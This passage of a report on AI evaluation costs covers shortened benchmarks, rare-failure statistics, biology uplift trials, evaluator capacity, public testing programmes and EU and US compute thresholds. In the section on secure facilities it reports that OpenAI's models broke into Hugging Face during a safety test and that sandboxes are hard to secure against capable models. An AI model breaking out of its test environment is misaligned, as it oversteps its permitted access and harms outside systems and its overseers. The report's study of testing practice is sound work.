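> (correct answers on the 100 questions + sum of the predicted probabilities for the other 13,900) / 14,000

The score from the 100 weighted answers is noisy, because it rests on so few questions. The predicted score is steadier, but it can be consistently wrong if the formula fits the new model badly. The final estimate combines the two:

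> λ × weighted score + (1 − λ) × predicted score, where λ = b² / (b² + σ²/n)

In this formula, b is the typical error of the predictions, which the researchers measured on models left out of the fitting, σ² is how much a model's results vary from question to question, and n is the number of questions asked. The researchers divided σ² by four because well-chosen questions give a less noisy score than random ones. When the predictions are poor or the sample is large, λ is close to 1 and the estimate relies mostly on the model's actual answers.

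Estimates of MMLU scores based on 100 questions, 1/140 of the full test, were wrong by about 2 percentage points on average and almost never by more than 4. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests that includes MMLU, 180 questions could replace 29,000.

Most of this saving comes from the length of the original benchmark. The average error of 2 points isn't directly comparable to the ±9 points above, which is a range that covers 95% of samples. For a model with 70% accuracy, a score based on 100 random questions would be off by about 3.7 points on average, and reducing that error to 2 points would take about 335 random questions. Random sampling alone therefore makes the test about 42 times shorter, and choosing the questions with item response theory makes it another 3.4 times shorter.

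That extra saving depends on pooled data from about 300 models that had already answered all 14,000 questions, more than 4 million answers in total. For MMLU, this data was public and free, but a developer with a new or private benchmark has nothing comparable.

### Does it work for new models?

Using earlier models' answers to choose questions works only if the new model behaves like the earlier ones. Maia Polo and colleagues tested their method on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance, and the estimates were only slightly worse, which is encouraging for small companies that adapt a model to one field. But they expected larger errors for models that solve hard questions while failing easy ones, and after rapid gains in capability.

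Later research confirmed the second concern. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. All the methods became much less accurate when the new model was stronger than the models in the earlier data, and few then beat the plain average of a random sample. A company that thinks it has made a breakthrough should therefore be especially wary of a shortened test.

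Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple method beat most of the elaborate ones. It tests a model on a random sample of questions and predicts the rest using a regression fitted to earlier models' results. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, improved on this by using a more flexible regression and choosing questions whose results were informative about the total score without duplicating each other. Their method worked well with earlier results from only 30 models, but poorly with very few.

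Tracking a model during training is harder. Maia Polo and colleagues suggested their short tests for this purpose, but *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) found that estimates based on item response theory made the progress curves visibly noisier. A developer could mistake noise for a real change in the model.

Newer methods need less pooled data. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) uses a few "probe" models, which answer only a pool of candidate questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) can use incomplete records in which different models answered different questions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) applies the tinyBenchmarks formulas to earlier runs of an agent that its developers keep changing. The last approach may suit a small company best, because the company can save results from earlier versions of its own agent.

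### Dropping tasks that are too easy or too hard

If every model solves a task, the task can't help to rank them, and the same is true if every model fails it. Item response theory makes this precise. In a common version with a single ability, the information that a question provides about a model's ability is

> a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply that chance rises with ability. P × (1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, at 0.25. It is 0.21 when P is 30% or 70%, and less than 0.05 when P is 95%.

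*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) presents a method that chooses questions during the test. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that would be most informative at that level. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety benchmarks. According to Ling and colleagues, one drawback is that different models take different tests, which makes their results harder to compare and reproduce.

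For agents, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes a simpler filter, which keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. For the six benchmarks with cost data, the median costs of a run add up to $723. The filter would save about $447 of that, assuming cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks.

The filter kept agents in much the same order. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking, the filtered tests averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87, while a random sample could fall as low as 0.54. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable, especially for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. A developer that uses the filter should therefore report a rank instead of a score.

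Agent evaluations can't shrink as much as question lists because they have few tasks to begin with. A benchmark with 50 tasks already has a margin of error of ±13 percentage points for an agent that solves 70% of them.

The saving may still not be enough for a small developer. In the earlier example of a $500,000 project, testing ten versions eight times each cost $356,000. Removing 63% of the tasks, the average reduction across the seven benchmarks, would lower this to about $132,000, or 26% of the budget.

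The filter also fails on some benchmarks. SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only four of its 65 tasks in the right range. The developer needs full results from at least 5 to 10 agents to know which tasks to keep, and from about 15 for a stable choice. If it has to pay for 15 full runs itself, it needs about 24 shortened runs to recover the cost. A sudden jump in capability can make the selection out of date before then.

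For dangerous-capability tests, the filter could remove the tasks that most need to be kept. A task that no earlier model has solved is useless for ranking those models, but the first model to solve it may be dangerous in a new way.

EarlyEval, a method from Shi and colleagues, shortens the attempts instead of the list of tasks. It stops an agent partway through a task when success or failure looks predictable. The prediction can draw on the reference answer and on records of other agents' attempts, so pooled data can also help this method.

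### Tests that train a model

These methods save almost nothing when the test involves training a model, as in The Well, MLE-bench and PaperBench. The Hugging Face survey found no general way to shorten such tests. In The Well, for instance, the 80 training runs cover 16 datasets with five settings each. A developer that skipped some datasets would not know how its design handles those kinds of physics.

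Developers can spend less by measuring something narrower. OpenAI offers a Code-Dev version of PaperBench, in which agents write the code for reproducing a paper but nobody runs it. This halves the agent's usage fees to about $4,000 for 20 papers and cuts grading costs from $66 to $10 per paper. The result shows how well the agent writes research code, but not whether the code reproduces the paper's findings.

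Another option is to do the training once and publish the results. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that search for good neural-network designs, provides a table of results from networks trained in advance, which took more than 100 years of processor time. Researchers can look up a design's performance instead of training it, but only if the design is in the table.

### Why rare failures need long tests

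Some failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, matter even if they happen only once in a thousand uses. A short test with no failures is weak evidence that a model is safe.

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one for which this probability is 5%:

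> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so after n trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. For 100 trials this is 3%, or about one failure in 33 uses. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so 3,000 trials are no longer enough to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

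An attempt on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs $1.84 on average. At that price, 3,000 trials would cost about $5,500 for each version of the model, and 30,000 would cost about $55,000.

Choosing informative questions helps little here. If a model succeeds 99.9% of the time, P × (1 − P) is about 0.001, so a typical trial provides about 1/250 as much information as one with even odds. Running 300 prompts ten times each is not the same as running 3,000 independent trials, because a prompt that triggers the failure may not be among the 300. The bound applies only to the kind of use the trials represent. An attacker looks for prompts that make the model fail and may find them much more often than ordinary users would.

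Developers can use fewer trials when failures follow a pattern. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, created many variants of school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. For one model, 82% of the failures on one problem involved the fraction 2/7. Their program searched for such patterns, tested the failure-prone variants more often, and adjusted the estimated failure rate to account for the extra testing. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer trials than random sampling for the same precision.

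The method revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one problem, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other. However, the researchers needed problems with parts that a program could vary and enough failures to learn from, so they left out cases where failures were too rare. The method therefore doesn't help a developer that has seen no failures, and it would be harder to apply to open-ended work.

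### Which decisions a short test can support

A short test is good enough to reject a clearly worse version, find a large loss of skill after a change, or draw up a shortlist. *Random Is Almost Enough?* recommends shortened benchmarks for such quick comparisons, but advises developers to report full results for the final evaluation where feasible. Ling and colleagues also note that published results need full runs to be comparable with leaderboards and earlier work.

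Choosing between two similar agents can take nearly the whole benchmark. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used completed test records to check how early an evaluator could have stopped and still picked the same winner. The partial test had to cover every group of tasks, give the wrong answer in no more than 5% of cases in either direction, and leave no more than 25% of comparisons undecided. Meeting these conditions took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, 25% on tau-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified, while 95% was not enough on SWE-bench Lite.

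These results are consistent with the success of the 30% to 70% filter. A ranking of many agents can be almost right even if some adjacent agents are in the wrong order, but a developer choosing between two adjacent agents needs their order to be right. The comparison is easier if a small difference doesn't matter. Huang needed fewer SWE-bench Lite tasks when testing only whether one agent was better by at least 5 or 10 percentage points. A developer should decide how large an improvement it cares about before testing, and accept "undecided" as a possible result.

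A short test also tends to overstate the accuracy of the top-scoring model. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer tests each on its own random sample of 100 questions. The best score will be about 77% on average, just by luck. The developer can use the short test to choose a version, but should test that version again on new questions before publishing a score.

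A predicted score can also hide problems that a full run would expose. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts benchmark scores from a model's results on other benchmarks, acknowledges that running a benchmark can show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs this detail, and needs thousands of trials to find rare but serious failures.

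## What else does testing require, and who could supply it?

Testing whether a model could help someone make a virus or break into a company's network takes more than computing power. A developer also needs specialists, people to compare the model with, test material that isn't public, secure places to work, and evaluators who have time to do the work. Small developers seldom have these, and most public programmes offer other kinds of support.

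### Specialists and human comparison groups

Specialists write the questions for a dangerous-capability test, decide which answers would be dangerous, and often take the test themselves to provide a baseline. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, the best model answered about 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22%. Without the experts' scores, the model's result would look mediocre.

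Testing can require hundreds of hours of expert time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each biology question. At that rate, three experts who each answered all 300 questions on a test would spend a combined 225 to 450 hours.

In cybersecurity, evaluators often measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. One test at the UK's AI Security Institute is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Models from Anthropic and OpenAI finished it much faster. The human time shows roughly how much skilled labour an attacker could save by using the model.

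METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, collected unusually detailed data on how human experts perform on RE-Bench, its set of seven AI research problems. Wijk and colleagues reported in 2024 that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and that METR paid them an average of about $1,855 per attempt. The attempts totaled 568 hours and cost about $132,000. Running a model on the same problems costs $140 to $840 in GPU time, so testing the experts cost at least 150 times as much.

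METR paid this once, and other developers can reuse the results. But models now take on longer tasks, and evaluators need new comparisons for those. At the same hourly rate, 71 attempts at 40-hour tasks would cost about $660,000.

Tests of biological risk often need novices as well as experts, because one of the main fears is that a model could enable an untrained person to do an expert's work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. About half could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

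On average, participants attended 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, which together came to about 22,600 hours. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. Even at the Massachusetts minimum wage of $15 an hour, their pay would come to about $340,000, before the cost of staff, materials and the laboratory. That is about two thirds of the $500,000 the small developer in the earlier example has for its whole project.

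The trial still did not settle the question. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group completed the three core tasks, while the researchers had planned for about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

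Computer-based studies are cheaper and can produce very different results. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on screen, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the difference probably comes mostly from the tasks. Handling cells and equipment takes practical skill, and both groups in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

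A developer that ran only the cheaper study might therefore overestimate how much its model helps in a laboratory. The laboratory trial could instead understate that help, because participants with more practice using AI might have done better. Its results on models from summer 2025 came out only in February 2026, so a small developer could not wait for a trial like this before each release.

### Restricted test material

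Evaluators keep some questions private so that models can't train on them and people can't look up the answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early. For the unpublished benchmarks, they used code names and hid the answers from the colleagues running the sessions.

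Other material is dangerous in itself. A detailed question about making a pathogen more harmful could teach its readers something, and a test of hacking skill may need software flaws that nobody has fixed. Such flaws cost up to $100,000 each, and Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Once someone publishes or fixes a flaw, it is useless as a secret test, so the evaluator has to keep buying new ones. One frontier developer suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws, but the model would then be looking for ways to attack real systems.

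Even if a small developer can pay for this material, the owner has to trust the developer not to leak the questions or train on them. It is safer for the owner to run the test and return only the results. This is simple once the model's weights are public, but by then the results are too late to influence the release. For the owner to test the model before release, the developer has to give the owner access to it.

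Government agencies can help create restricted tests. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks developed with the US government's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is. Small developers could benefit too if the centre also ran it on their models on request.

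### Secure facilities

Biological trials need a physical laboratory. Hong and colleagues used one rated biosafety level 2, for work with moderately hazardous microbes, and ran a morning and an afternoon session five days a week. Each group had its own space so that participants without AI couldn't learn from those with it. The researchers also needed safety training for everyone, ethics board approval, and advisers on virology and national security. Few language model developers have any of these resources.

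Cybersecurity tests need isolated networks, because a model that is good at hacking may attack systems outside the test. Axios reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. A small developer that tests a strong model with its refusals removed faces the same danger and has fewer people to notice and stop an attack. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help but don't solve the problem, because it is hard to build a secure sandbox for something much smarter than the sandbox's builders.

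### Who gets the evaluators' time?

Evaluators are short of time and computing power. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they had only days, instead of weeks, to study a model before its release. They said they often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits ruled out large tests in the time available. The UK institute's experiments showed how a tight token limit can hide a model's abilities. The institute also warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

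The largest developers have since asked for more of these evaluators' time. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access to the company, and that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

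METR therefore works with both companies, and also investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Few people can do this work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials describe the research community as small and close-knit. Evaluators seem to focus first on the largest developers, though the evidence is indirect because they don't generally publish how they divide their hours.

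Evaluators probably go where they expect the greatest risk. If only one team can test for a new and dangerous ability, it makes sense to send that team to the company most likely to have built a model with it. Higher fees can't be the whole explanation, because METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers.

But this reasoning weakens as open models catch up. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If an ability justified weeks of expert testing in a closed model, it deserves attention when it appears in an open one half a year later, especially since nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

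Smaller developers can get outside help if they have money. Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in 2025, had four organisations test Inkling before its release. Developers can also hire commercial firms; Curi notes that many companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, says that many existing evaluations ignore how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its answers vary. A customer should therefore ask what a commercial test covers before paying for it.

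Small developers may also not know whom to ask. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that someone broker relationships between third-party evaluators and AI companies. A broker could, for example, combine several small developers' requests into one project large enough to interest a specialist team.

### What public programmes offer

Several governments pay for AI testing, but their programmes differ in what they provide and whom they serve.

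| Programme | Who can use it | What it provides | Price to the user | Main users so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers whose models it chooses | Expert tests for serious risks | Free | Frontier developers |
| US centre, CAISSI | Developers that agree to work with it | Tests for national security risks | Free | Frontier developers |
| Inspect | Anyone | Software for running tests | Free | Public institutes and independent evaluators |
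| EU testing facilities | Technology companies | Trials in realistic settings | Lower for small companies | Makers of products such as robots and medical software |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | Companies preparing AI systems for the EU market | Supervised testing and legal guidance | Usually free for small companies | Developers of AI products in regulated fields |
| Singapore's AI Verify programmes | Mainly companies that deploy AI applications | Matching with testing firms, and test software | Software is free | Companies that deploy AI applications |
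| UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund | Organisations developing new ways to test AI | Share of £11 million | Grant | Assurance organisations |

Small model developers are not the main users of any of these programmes. The two government institutes come closest to having what these developers lack, but a developer can't simply book a test with them.

#### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its technical team is more than three times the size of Arcee's entire staff. It tests leading models before their release and sometimes tests open models, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small developer with a very capable open model might therefore get a free test, but only if the institute chooses to run one.

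In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the institute depends on the goodwill of frontier developers because it can't compel them to share models. In September 2026 the White House asked those companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The companies restored access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more for Britain's commercial testing firms, for example by helping them become trusted providers and by defining what public buyers should require of them. They acknowledge that this would take a political decision to widen the institute's mandate, and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

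Their plan would help small developers indirectly, because more testing firms would mean more capacity and perhaps lower prices. A service that tested small developers' models directly would help sooner but would take up the same scarce staff.

The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less to share. It gets $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking in August why it no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. This is a loss for small developers, because a published test can show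 them how to test their own models.

The centre's future is unclear. In June a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that would establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some critics worry that closer ties to the White House could politicise the centre's findings, while others argue they could bring it more prominence and money, according to the Associated Press. For now, the NIST programme that tests outside developers' models on unseen data is probably a better fit for a small American company, though it doesn't replace a test for dangerous capabilities.

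#### Free software

Inspect, the UK institute's open-source software for running evaluations, is the easiest form of public help to use. Anyone can download it without applying. It handles routine work such as sending questions to a model, running agents in a sandbox, scoring the results and keeping records. Several national institutes and independent evaluators use it, and Zhang and colleagues used it to test models on multiple-choice biology questions.

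Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect Inspect to lower costs for new testing firms, and it should do the same for small developers. A team that would otherwise spend a week preparing a benchmark may find that someone has already prepared it. But the developer still pays for the computing power and needs someone who can interpret the results. Inspect also can't provide the private questions that a serious biology test depends on.

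#### European facilities and sandboxes

The EU has four networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for manufacturing, health care, farming and cities. The Commission and the member states set them up with more than €220 million over five years. A company can, for instance, try a robot in a model factory or test medical software with a hospital. These facilities suit a company with a product for one of the four fields, but they were not designed to test whether a general-purpose language model could help a novice make a weapon.

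A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave each member state until August 2026 to open at least one. Small companies get priority and free access, although authorities may recover exceptional costs. Participants get advice on what the law requires and a written report that they can use as evidence of compliance. Spain started early and chose 12 projects in 2025, all for uses that the Act treats as high-risk. A sandbox reduces legal uncertainty, but the regulator may not be able to provide virologists, hackers or a laboratory.

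European support for small model builders has come mainly as computing power. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, won two million GPU hours in an EU competition and used them to train an open model with 30 billion parameters. The EU's AI Factories, which are built around public supercomputers, also give small companies free computing time. A developer could use this time for long benchmark runs but would have to find the experts and restricted material elsewhere.

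#### Singapore's programmes

Singapore's government started the AI Verify Foundation to develop testing tools and practices. In a 2025 pilot, the foundation and a government agency matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Singapore later turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The foundation also offers Project Moonshot, free software for benchmarking and red-teaming.

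The matching service connects companies with people who know how to test, which free software can't do. However, it focuses on applications, such as a bank's or a hospital's chatbot, and most companies that need it are customers of model developers. A small developer could use Project Moonshot now, and a similar matching service for models would do much of what Thurnherr and colleagues want from a broker.

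#### Grants

Grants usually go to the people who create tests. The UK's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, for example, supports new assurance technologies. Such grants can still help small developers if the resulting tools are cheap or free. But the whole fund would cover only a few dozen laboratory trials even at $340,000 each, the minimum-wage pay estimated above, and a complete trial costs much more.

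### Should the public or the developer pay?

The argument for public money is strongest for resources that many developers can share. Once METR has paid $132,000 for its human comparison, a hundred developers can use it at no extra cost. No small developer would pay that much for something its competitors could then use for free. The same applies to private question sets and large trials with novices. Customers also won't demand as much testing as the public needs, because the victims of a biological attack or cyberattack would mostly be people who never bought the model.

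Public money could also preserve competition. If customers or regulators require tests that only the largest companies can afford, small developers may have to leave the market or skip the tests wherever they can.

However, companies that profit from a model could reasonably be expected to pay for its tests, as drug companies pay for clinical trials. A subsidy would also benefit investors in companies such as Arcee, which was valued at more than $1 billion in 2026. Worse, subsidised testing makes risky models cheaper to develop. If a company can't afford to test whether its model is dangerous, it arguably shouldn't publish the weights.

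Other industries offer precedents for both company-funded and government-funded testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points to financial audits and drug approval, where companies can't certify themselves. In both cases the company pays much of the cost. But the American government crash-tests cars itself and publishes the results, as the Associated Press notes in its story on CAISSI. At least one frontier developer, OpenAI, has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money, which would have taxpayers pay for more of the work.

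The objection is weaker when the public pays only for shared resources. Governments could fund the human comparisons, question sets and laboratories, and each developer could pay for testing its own model. The public would then not be paying for one company's product, and the developer would still have to consider the cost of testing when deciding what to build.

The remaining bill may still be too high for a small developer, so some regulators charge smaller companies less. The US Food and Drug Administration cuts the fee for most medical-device applications to a quarter of the standard rate for companies with up to $100 million in annual revenue. Those with up to $30 million pay nothing for their first application for premarket approval, the strictest kind of review. The EU's AI Act also calls for lower fees for small companies when an outside body assesses their high-risk systems.

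How much a small company pays for testing depends heavily on the method of charging. Suppose a testing service costs $10 million a year, as CAISSI does, and serves one company with $20 billion in revenue and 50 companies with $5 million each. If all 51 pay the same amount, each owes about $196,000, which is 4% of a small company's revenue. If they pay in proportion to revenue, each owes just under 0.05% of its revenue, which is about $2,500 for a small company and $9.9 million for the large one.

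Revenue is a poor measure of risk, however. A start-up with wealthy investors and a powerful open model may have almost no sales, so it would pay next to nothing under this formula. Basing the fee on the higher of revenue and spending on model development would prevent this. The formula also makes the service depend on one company for 99% of its income, which could threaten its independence.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes an opt-in system in which industry fees would fund accredited auditors and a federal clearinghouse would assign them to audits. This only works if large developers volunteer to pay, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done at least once. They will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If the government reserved some of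 the laboratory's time for smaller developers, they could get tests they could never afford to set up themselves.

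## Which small and mid-sized developers are required to test?

Most small developers have no legal duty to test their models for dangerous capabilities. As of December 2026, the main EU and American rules on advanced models don't cover them, usually because they use too little computing power or earn too little. Even large developers rarely have to hire an outside evaluator.

The rules measure computing power in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs while training a model.

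| Rule | Who is covered | Duty to test for serious risks | Duty to use an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models above about 10²³ operations | None, but most must document their testing | None |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and of others that the Commission designates | Yes | Only for companies that sign the code of practice, with exceptions |
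| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, if revenue exceeds $500 million | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, if revenue exceeds $500 million | None |
| White House framework | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities | None, because taking part is voluntary | None |

### Three kinds of threshold

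A computing threshold is the easiest to apply, because a developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts. It exempts most small firms without any paperwork. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount.

A revenue threshold exempts companies that can't afford testing, but it can also exempt a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and no sales.

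A capability threshold is closest to the actual concern, but a developer may have to pay for tests just to find out whether the law requires it to test. The threshold can also rise as the most advanced models improve, as it does in the EU, where "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of those models.

### How many operations does a small model take?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for ordinary language models:

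> C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²⁴, operations.

The company can check this against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the training would take about a million chip-hours. The table shows what each threshold would mean for this model, assuming an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour.

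| Operations | Training tokens for a 30-billion-parameter model | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | 0.56 trillion | 56,000 | $140,000 |
| 1.8 × 10²⁴ (this company) | 10 trillion | 1 million | $2.5 million |
| 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | 56 trillion | 5.6 million | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ (California and New York) | 560 trillion | 56 million | $140 million |

The company is far above the first EU threshold, but it reaches 18% of the second and less than 2% of the American threshold. A mid-sized developer with a budget like Arcee AI's $20 million could reach the second EU threshold.

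The formula overstates training compute if a company enters all the parameters of a model that uses only some of them for each token. Arcee's Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, so the main training run took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Entering all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, about four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

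When checking a model against that threshold, developers must also count the computing power they used to generate private training data, including data they threw away. They don't have to count what they used for evaluations or red-teaming, so extra testing can't push a model over the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

### What the EU requires

The company's model counts as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act because it can generate text and its training took more than 10²³ operations. The company must write technical documentation that covers how it tested the model and what it found, but the Act doesn't specify which tests providers of such models must run. The company must also give information to customers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These rules also apply to foreign companies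 that offer their models in the EU, which must have a representative there.

A company that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence still needs the copyright policy and the data summary, but not the technical documentation. This exemption doesn't apply if the licence forbids commercial use or makes users pay once they reach a certain size. The 30-person company in the earlier example, which plans to publish its model's weights, could meet these rules without running any of the four tests.

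#### Models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and open-source models get no exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial tests. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

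A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, for example by submitting benchmark scores. A mid-sized company with an unremarkable model could be exempted this way, but it has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards doesn't qualify a model for an exemption.

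Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means that the Commission considers adequate. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is as safe as one that has already passed an assessment or the company has searched for an evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter to small companies because evaluators have so little time. Smaller signatories can also ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, for support.

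The European Commission can also test general-purpose models itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model, including its weights and source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This power isn't limited to models above 10²⁵ operations, so a small provider could face an outside evaluation even if it had no duty to arrange one.

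#### Companies that adapt a model

Companies that adapt someone else's model usually don't have these duties. The Commission treats them as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the adaptation used more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

For the 30-billion-parameter model, the one-third threshold is 6 × 10²³ operations, equivalent to further training on about 3.3 trillion tokens. A $500,000 adaptation project would fall below that threshold because it could buy at most 3.6 × 10²³ operations at $2.50 per chip-hour.

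If the company doesn't know how much computing power the original model took and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $4.7 million. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³, or about $47,000, so the same $500,000 project could cross it. A company that crosses this lower threshold has to document only its own changes. But a company that makes a large enough change to a model with systemic risk takes on the testing duties as well.

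#### Relief for smaller companies

The EU has eased the AI Act for smaller companies, mostly in the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, extended several of these concessions to "small mid-caps".

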